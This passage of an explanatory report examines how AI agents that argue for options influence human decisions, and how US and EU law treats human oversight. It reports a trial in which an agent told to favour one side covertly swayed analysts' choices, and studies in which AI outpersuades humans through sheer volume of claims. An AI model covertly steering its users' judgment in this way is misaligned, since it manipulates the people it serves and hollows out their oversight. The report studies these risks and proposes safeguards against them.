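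Even if the analysts knew how much the agent had influenced them, they did not say so in their written reasons. A board member reading one of these reports would have seen a defensible method, sound reasons and an expert's name, but no sign that a coin flip had probably decided the method. An evidence trace would not have revealed this either, because it does not record who chose the argument.

According to KIberblick, the researchers conclude that an expert's signature is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgment. This undermines the hope that people can answer for the decisions left to them. The analysts could explain why their method was reasonable, but many had never considered why to prefer it to the alternative. Whether the law would still treat such a decision as the analyst's own is a separate question.

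### Would an ordinary agent have the same effect?

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, so early results could have influenced the plan. This matters more for the borderline results than for a 72-point difference, which is unlikely to depend on a subtle choice of analysis.

The task may have made people easier to influence. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The data were synthetic, and the recommendation would not affect any real farmer. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for years might have had stronger views about whether yield or cost mattered more.

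Unlike ordinary agents, this one also had instructions to favour a side. But ordinary agents still have preferences, and when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

That consistency could make the influence harder to notice in practice. In the trial, coin flips decided which preferences each analyst's agent had, so the researchers could compare the results. If every team in an industry uses an agent with the same preferences, no such comparison is possible. Several teams might choose the same method because of their agents and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

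Working without an agent might still be worse. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these gaps. But gaps this large are a good reason to look for a way to keep the agent's help while reducing its influence on judgment calls.

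### Showing people the choices an agent made

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work, so that people notice there is a choice to make. Organisations could decide in advance which choices need an expert's independent judgment and allow time for it. Every agent in the trial argued for one side, so the trial did not test any of these remedies.

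Turner recommends giving the agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner thinks analysts should be able to say how their conclusions might change under the alternatives before they sign a report.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. In their example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a class trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks that the price matches the website and fits the budget, but has to pay an unexpected surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's steps does not reveal the problem, because the answer is valid for the request as written. The teacher needed to know that a different assumption would have led to a different price.

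In the experiment, 48 people stated their beliefs about a question, looked at an AI agent's analysis of relevant data, and stated their beliefs again. In one condition, they saw a single defensible analysis with an extreme result. In others, they saw three or nine analyses that made different choices about the same data. With several analyses, people gave the extreme result less weight, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all the defensible results. With only one analysis, people rarely thought of specific alternatives, even when the researchers asked what they would try next.

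People also found the task more demanding with several analyses. Some of the extra effort seems to have been useful, since they reported slightly more of the kind that helps people understand. Nine analyses were little better than three, and people reported slightly more useful effort with three.

The experiment's design favoured showing alternatives, because the single analysis was deliberately extreme and almost any others would have moved people back towards the middle. The median may also be wrong, since it depends on which analyses someone considered defensible enough to include. A designer who chooses which three analyses to display can therefore steer people much as one who chooses arguments can.

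Other designs describe the agent's choices in words. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) presents Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's work. Its "decision" cards name choices that the user's request left open, such as which formula to use or how to interpret an ambiguous instruction. Before Sidecar, people had struggled to pick out the important decisions from the agent's running account of its reasoning. Some cards cite that account or the agent's code, while others are based only on the user's request. Sidecar tracks the difference so that people can judge how much weight to give each card.

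A system could instead ask the user about each choice as it arises. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, users responded well to clarifying questions. But the researchers expected that asking about every decision, such as whether to trust a source, would overburden users. The researchers also listed the agent's assumptions on the screen, and users wanted to see more about the alternatives it had not pursued.

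A busy person can't review every choice, so either the designer or the software has to pick the ones worth showing. A card about the weighting of farms would not help the farming cooperative much if the choice between yield and cost were left out.

### Why informative arguments persuade

People who can see both options may still favour the one supported by more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

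AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by about 8. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, so its advantage extended to at least one small decision.

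The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at spotting false claims. How strongly they suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how much it did.

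Limiting the AI to human length and speed changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that appeals to a given person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, a patient could favour the treatment with the longer list of advantages without thinking much about any of them.

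Accurate claims can also persuade people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that persuaded people, and 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy test. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. Such a disclosure might have helped the analysts, who did not know that their agent had a side to argue. Designers would find it harder to disclose an unintended preference, since they may not know it exists.

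AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted five to ten months later. That may be somewhat reassuring in politics, where people hear many other arguments before they vote, but it is less so in medicine, where a patient may have had an operation before the effect fades.

However, changes of opinion do not always lead to matching changes in decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) studied everyday decisions in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant does not tailor its arguments to them. But the features that made the assistant more or less persuasive had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it.

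### What a slight imbalance might do

The agent in the trial argued for only one option. A system meant to be neutral would argue for each, but it might still give six points in favour of a caesarean and five in favour of a vaginal birth. None of these experiments tested such a small imbalance, but the results from Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough guess at its effect.

In their second experiment, AI raised agreement by 4.2 points more when it made about 37 claims than when the researchers restricted it and it made about 12. If the number of claims explains this entire difference, and each doubling has the same effect, a doubling would add about 2.6 points and going from five claims to six would add about 0.7. If the arguments on the two sides offset each other, the extra argument for the caesarean would then shift the average opinion by less than 1 point out of 100.

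This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The effect may be smaller because people who can compare both sides may discount a weak extra point. It may be larger because one omitted argument may matter more than all the others. A list that left out the woman's vertical scar could have as many arguments for as against and still lead her to a dangerous choice.

Even a small shift in opinion can change the decisions of people who are nearly undecided, as many people are likely to be when choosing between two reasonable options is difficult. The system would also shift everyone who used it in the same direction. If a task involved several decisions, as the analysis for the cooperative did, small shifts at each stage could add up.

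Designers could look for this kind of steering with the same coin-flip method, by randomly varying which option the system presents first or in more detail and comparing what people choose. The trial's 200 decisions about method were enough to easily detect a 72-point effect, but a test of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points when opinion is evenly divided. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 3,100 decisions, so a system could change the choice of one person in twenty and still appear neutral in a test as large as this trial.

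## American and European rules on whether a human really decides

The analysts in Anthropic's trial signed off on choices that their agent had heavily influenced. Doctors and bank officers who use software can end up in the same position, and lawmakers have to define how large a part a person must play to count as having made the decision. American law exempts some clinical software from regulation if doctors can check the basis for its advice. European law restricts fully automated decisions and places duties on companies that sell or use high-risk AI. Software that gives arguments without a recommendation benefits less from these rules than its designers might expect.

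### The American exemption for clinical software

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption, which covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

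1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

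For software that presents arguments for and against options, the most important question is whether the doctor can review the basis for what it shows. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it works and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data.

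Two of the FDA's examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and picks out those that best match the patient. The depression program does not make the full reports available or identify the closest matches, so the FDA regulates it as a device. Showing the evidence behind a ranking can therefore determine whether a program needs clearance.

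However, the exemption depends on what the developer intends and provides, and doctors may not use what they are given. Many doctors in the CAPSULE experiment never opened the reasons, yet a program with the same display could still qualify for the exemption. The FDA says that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", so many developers can assume, without testing, that doctors will check the reasons.

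The FDA also accepts that exempt software may "influence" a decision, as long as its maker does not intend it to replace or direct the doctor's judgment. It asks developers to prioritize the most relevant information so that they don't overload doctors. This is sensible, but it means the developer chooses which arguments a busy doctor sees first. The FDA expects recommendations to use inputs that omit nothing material, which would count against a program that ignored a pregnant woman's old scar. It has no similar test for the order or wording of the arguments.

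### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA used to be stricter about software that gave one answer. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency warned in its 2022 guidance that automation bias may be more likely when people see a single output than when they see a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA was imposing conditions Congress had not written into the law. The National Law Review reports that the FDA defended its position in January 2025, when it rejected a formal petition. The agency relaxed that position a year later.

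Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives one specific recommendation still falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, and because the guidance is not binding, the FDA could decide to enforce the rules later.

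Under the "only one option" wording, the program can recommend a caesarean without coming under the device rules if the woman's scar is vertical and rules out a vaginal birth. If the scar is horizontal and both kinds of birth are reasonable, the same recommendation would bring the program under those rules. Sometimes the software itself will have to judge which situation applies. The FDA gives the example of a diagnostic program that usually lists several possibilities but may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

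A ranked list needs no such allowance, because the FDA treats ranked and unranked lists the same way. A developer who wants to recommend an option and keep the exemption can therefore put it at the top of a list. Doctors may well treat the top option as a recommendation, as they seem to have done in CAPSULE.

Urgent decisions remain outside the exemption. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA slides on the new rules, explain that the agency no longer counts time pressure against software when judging whether it supports a doctor's judgment. The agency now considers time pressure only when judging whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, since a doctor in a hurry may not have time. An urgent single recommendation therefore does not benefit from the FDA's new leniency. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future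 risk of heart problems can benefit, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and cites one conference paper from 2004 as evidence. The pathology experiment only partly supports this, because a time limit made errors from automation bias larger but not more common. The FDA has also dropped its statement that single answers may make automation bias more likely. The house-price experiment gives that concern some support, because hiding the prediction reduced overreliance. But clinicians who treated simulated emergencies did better with recommendations than without AI, even though the FDA is most cautious about urgent situations.

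The FDA is now considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed scale of independence that runs from information that does not direct action, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. Software that lists arguments for each option would presumably go at the bottom. But the scale measures independence rather than persuasiveness, and the agent in Anthropic's trial was highly persuasive even though it left every choice to the analyst. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that these ideas are for discussion and do not change FDA policy.

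### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with its latest amendments.

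Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The system must also help them remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it provides "information or recommendations" for a human decision. Software that only lists arguments still provides information, so leaving out the recommendation does not remove this duty.

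But awareness is a weak remedy, since earlier training and prompts achieved little. Article 14 also does not specify how many of a system's mistakes an overseer should be able to catch, so a developer could supply a warning and an override button without knowing whether anyone would use it at the right time.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk rules even though their use is on the Act's high-risk list. To qualify, a system must not pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or a task that prepares for a human assessment. The Act's introduction gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparation.

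A list of arguments is meant to inform the choice, so it may well influence the outcome, even though a company could claim that listing them is also just preparation for a decision. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. A program that sorts a loan applicant's payslips might qualify for the exemption, but one that argues from those payslips that the applicant is unlikely to repay would not.

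Companies that use the exemption must document their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced how much information they have to enter. The same regulation, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

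| High-risk systems | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A bank could therefore still be using a system in 2029 that its developer never had to design for effective oversight.

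### When a credit score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

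In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets.

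SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

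The court also worried about a gap in people's rights. Anyone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank, which usually does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency would know but would have no duty to tell her. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the ruling places the obligation on the credit agency as well as the lender.

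Awkwardly, the ruling makes an agency's legal position depend partly on how its customers use its scores. That position could differ between two banks that buy identical scores if one relies on them almost entirely and the other treats them as a minor factor. The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The National Law Review reports that the court sent the case back to Germany for a judge to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

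In February 2025, the same court clarified what people can ask to know about automated decisions. An Austrian customer was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used their data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough.

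The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

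### One system under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a program that lists sourced arguments for and against each option and recommends none. One version helps obstetricians choose between a caesarean and a vaginal birth. The table shows how changes to this version would probably affect its status under American rules.

| Medical version | Status in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
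| Lists sourced arguments for both births | exempt | the doctor can review their basis |
| Also ranks the births | exempt | the FDA allows ranked lists |
| Recommends one birth when both are reasonable | device | it gives a specific directive |
| Recommends the only appropriate birth | device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | there is one clinically appropriate option |
| Omits the sources | device | the doctor can't review the basis |
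| Analyses signals from the baby's heart monitor | device | it processes signals |
| Helps during an emergency in labour | device | the doctor has too little time |
| Advises the patient directly | device | the exemption covers only professionals |

Dropping the recommendation matters in only one part of this table, where both types of birth are reasonable. The type of data, the sources, the user and the time available are at least as important. The last row is also a problem for tools like REACT, which a counsellor and patient used together. A version for the counsellor might be exempt, but the company would probably lose the exemption if it offered the same display to patients at home.

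In the EU, even the first version would probably be a medical device. European device law covers software that provides information for treatment decisions and usually requires an outside body to assess it. The AI Act would then treat the program as high-risk from August 2028. The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply, because it covers only the Act's list of high-risk uses, not AI in regulated products.

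The other version gives a bank officer arguments for and against lending to an applicant. The FDA does not regulate loans, but a separate American legal requirement makes lenders give rejected applicants specific reasons. In Europe, the program's legal status would depend on both what it does and how the officer uses it.

| Loan version | AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR rule on automated decisions |
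|---|---|---|
| Sorts and translates the applicant's documents | probably exempt as preparation | unlikely to apply |
| Lists arguments about whether the applicant will repay, which the officer weighs | high-risk | unlikely to apply |
| Gives the same list, but the officer refuses almost everyone with a negative one | high-risk | may apply |
| Refuses applicants automatically | high-risk | applies |

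The program is identical in the second and third rows, and only the officer's behaviour changes. This difference would not affect the FDA's exemption, which depends on what the developer intended. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, so it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to a list of arguments. But the court defined "decision" broadly, and a list with nine points against the applicant and one in favour could affect an officer much as a low score would.

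It would also be hard to tell how strongly the officer relied on the list. Suppose the officer refused 190 of 200 applicants whose lists were mostly negative. That 95% sounds like "almost all cases", but a careful officer might have refused most of them without the program. The bank could find out by giving officers old applications and randomly removing the list from half of them. If officers refused 95% with the list and 90% without it, the list had little influence, but if they refused only 50% without it, the influence was large. The court did not ask for such a test, so a bank could have trouble with the rule simply because its officers and its software usually agreed.

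### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in charge also gives others someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator, who may have had little control, takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. People blamed the operators for misreading the situation, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

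A doctor could be in a similar position if a list of arguments left out the one that mattered. The developer could say that its software had recommended nothing and that the doctor had chosen freely. A developer whose program had recommended the wrong operation would find this defence harder to use. Withholding a recommendation may therefore make it easier to blame the doctor, even if the software influenced the choice.

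A doctor with sources and opposing arguments has more control than an operator with one misleading light. It is fair to expect the doctor to accept more responsibility if they had time to use the sources and arguments and could reasonably have found the missing fact. The doctors in the mock consultations expected to be liable either way but still preferred information to recommendations, perhaps because they wanted to make the decisions they would be blamed for.

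### Does oversight make bad tools respectable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that most people can't do what the policies require, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies may then do harm by reassuring officials and the public about tools that they would otherwise reject. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a tool's failures to front-line staff.

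In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let sentencing judges consider a commercial program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the company kept its method secret. The court said that the prediction must not determine the sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits. It did not require evidence that the warnings would change how judges used the program.

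Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the tool. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people its decisions affect.

Supporters of evaluative AI could reply that much of the research on oversight tested systems that give scores and recommendations, and that people may do better when they can examine the evidence on both sides. The results of the house-price and income experiments were too mixed to support this assumption. An agency relying on it would need to test its own system with its own staff, as Green asks.

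Besides catching a computer's mistakes, human oversight lets people supply facts that the software lacks. A loan applicant can tell an officer that a missed payment was the bank's own error, and the officer can correct it. An automated system with an appeal process could offer some of this, but only after a refusal, and only to applicants who know how to appeal. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, although it does not justify using an inaccurate tool.

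Another objection is that dropping the requirement for oversight might leave people with the same algorithms and no human check. Green's proposal avoids this only if agencies are willing to abandon tools that fail. For a tool already in use, a more modest step would be to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the overseers catch. If they caught 4 out of 20, the agency could no longer claim that human review made the tool safe.

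### Who should answer for what

The AI Act gives separate duties to the system's developer (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must supply instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. The duties of the individual doctor or loan officer come mostly from professional standards and employment law.

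A reasonable way to divide responsibility is to make each party answer for what it could control.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | the arguments the software can produce, and their order, wording and sources | missing or misleading arguments, and weak testing |
| Deploying organisation | who uses the software, for which decisions, with what data and how much time | unsuitable uses, missing data and rushed decisions |
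| Decision-maker | the questions they ask, the evidence they check and the final choice | ignoring evidence they had time to consider, or choosing without good reasons |

Suppose the pregnant woman has a vaginal birth and her scar, which turns out to be vertical, tears. If the software had the surgeon's note but the list did not warn about the scar, the developer is mainly responsible. If the warning was missing because the hospital never connected the software to its older records, the hospital is mainly responsible. If the list included the warning and the doctor ignored it, the doctor has to explain why, unless the hospital allowed three minutes for a decision that needed thirty.

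The developer may have known that hospitals often lack old records, and the doctor could also have asked the woman about her first operation. When responsibility is divided, each party still has the full duty to be careful, and one party's mistake should not excuse the others.

A new EU directive on product liability covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that it was negligent. They still have to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if the fault lay in how a program selected its arguments.

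### What a record should contain

None of this can work unless someone can reconstruct the decision. Anthropic's trial found that people seldom mention an AI's influence when they explain their choices afterwards, so their own account is not enough. The table shows what a useful record of the caesarean decision might contain.

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
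| Arguments shown | the full text in its original order, including any ranking | whether the list was incomplete or slanted |
| Evidence opened | the doctor opened the guideline but not the surgeon's note | what the doctor checked |
| The person's reasons | the doctor's provisional view, final choice and explanation | whether and why the doctor changed their mind |
| The system's version | the model, settings, instructions and edition of the guideline | whether a known fault or later update matters |

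The hospital should save the arguments themselves, because the software's version may not be enough to recreate them. A language model can word the same case differently each time, and someone may since have corrected the patient's records. Saving the arguments the software generated but did not display would also help. If the warning about the scar was among them, investigators would know the problem lay in how the software chose what to show.

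A log of which sources a doctor opened may not show how carefully the doctor weighed the evidence. Many people don't open every source, and a doctor who opens one may not read it. Doctors who know the hospital is tracking them may open everything to look thorough. A doctor may also leave a source unopened without being careless, because they already know the guideline or have read the surgeon's note elsewhere.

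The doctor's reasons are most informative if the record also includes the doctor's view from before they saw the arguments. A change from "probably vaginal birth" to "caesarean" shows that something changed the doctor's mind, though it could have been a conversation with the patient. A short sentence is enough to record the earlier view. If the form requires a long answer, busy doctors will paste in the software's arguments, which the record already contains.

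The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. It does not specifically require a record of the arguments the system showed or of the person's reasons for their choice. Six months is also short for medicine, where patients may discover an injury or bring a claim years later. But keeping more information for longer could expose patients' private details and let employers monitor staff.

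Elish's argument is a reason for the record to cover more than the doctor's actions. If the hospital logs every click by the doctor but keeps nothing about how the developer selected the arguments or how little time the rota allowed, nearly all the evidence investigators find will be against the doctor. The hospital should record the time available and any missing data alongside the doctor's actions, and the developer should keep its test results and a history of changes to the software. Patients and doctors would need access to these records to challenge the official account of what went wrong.
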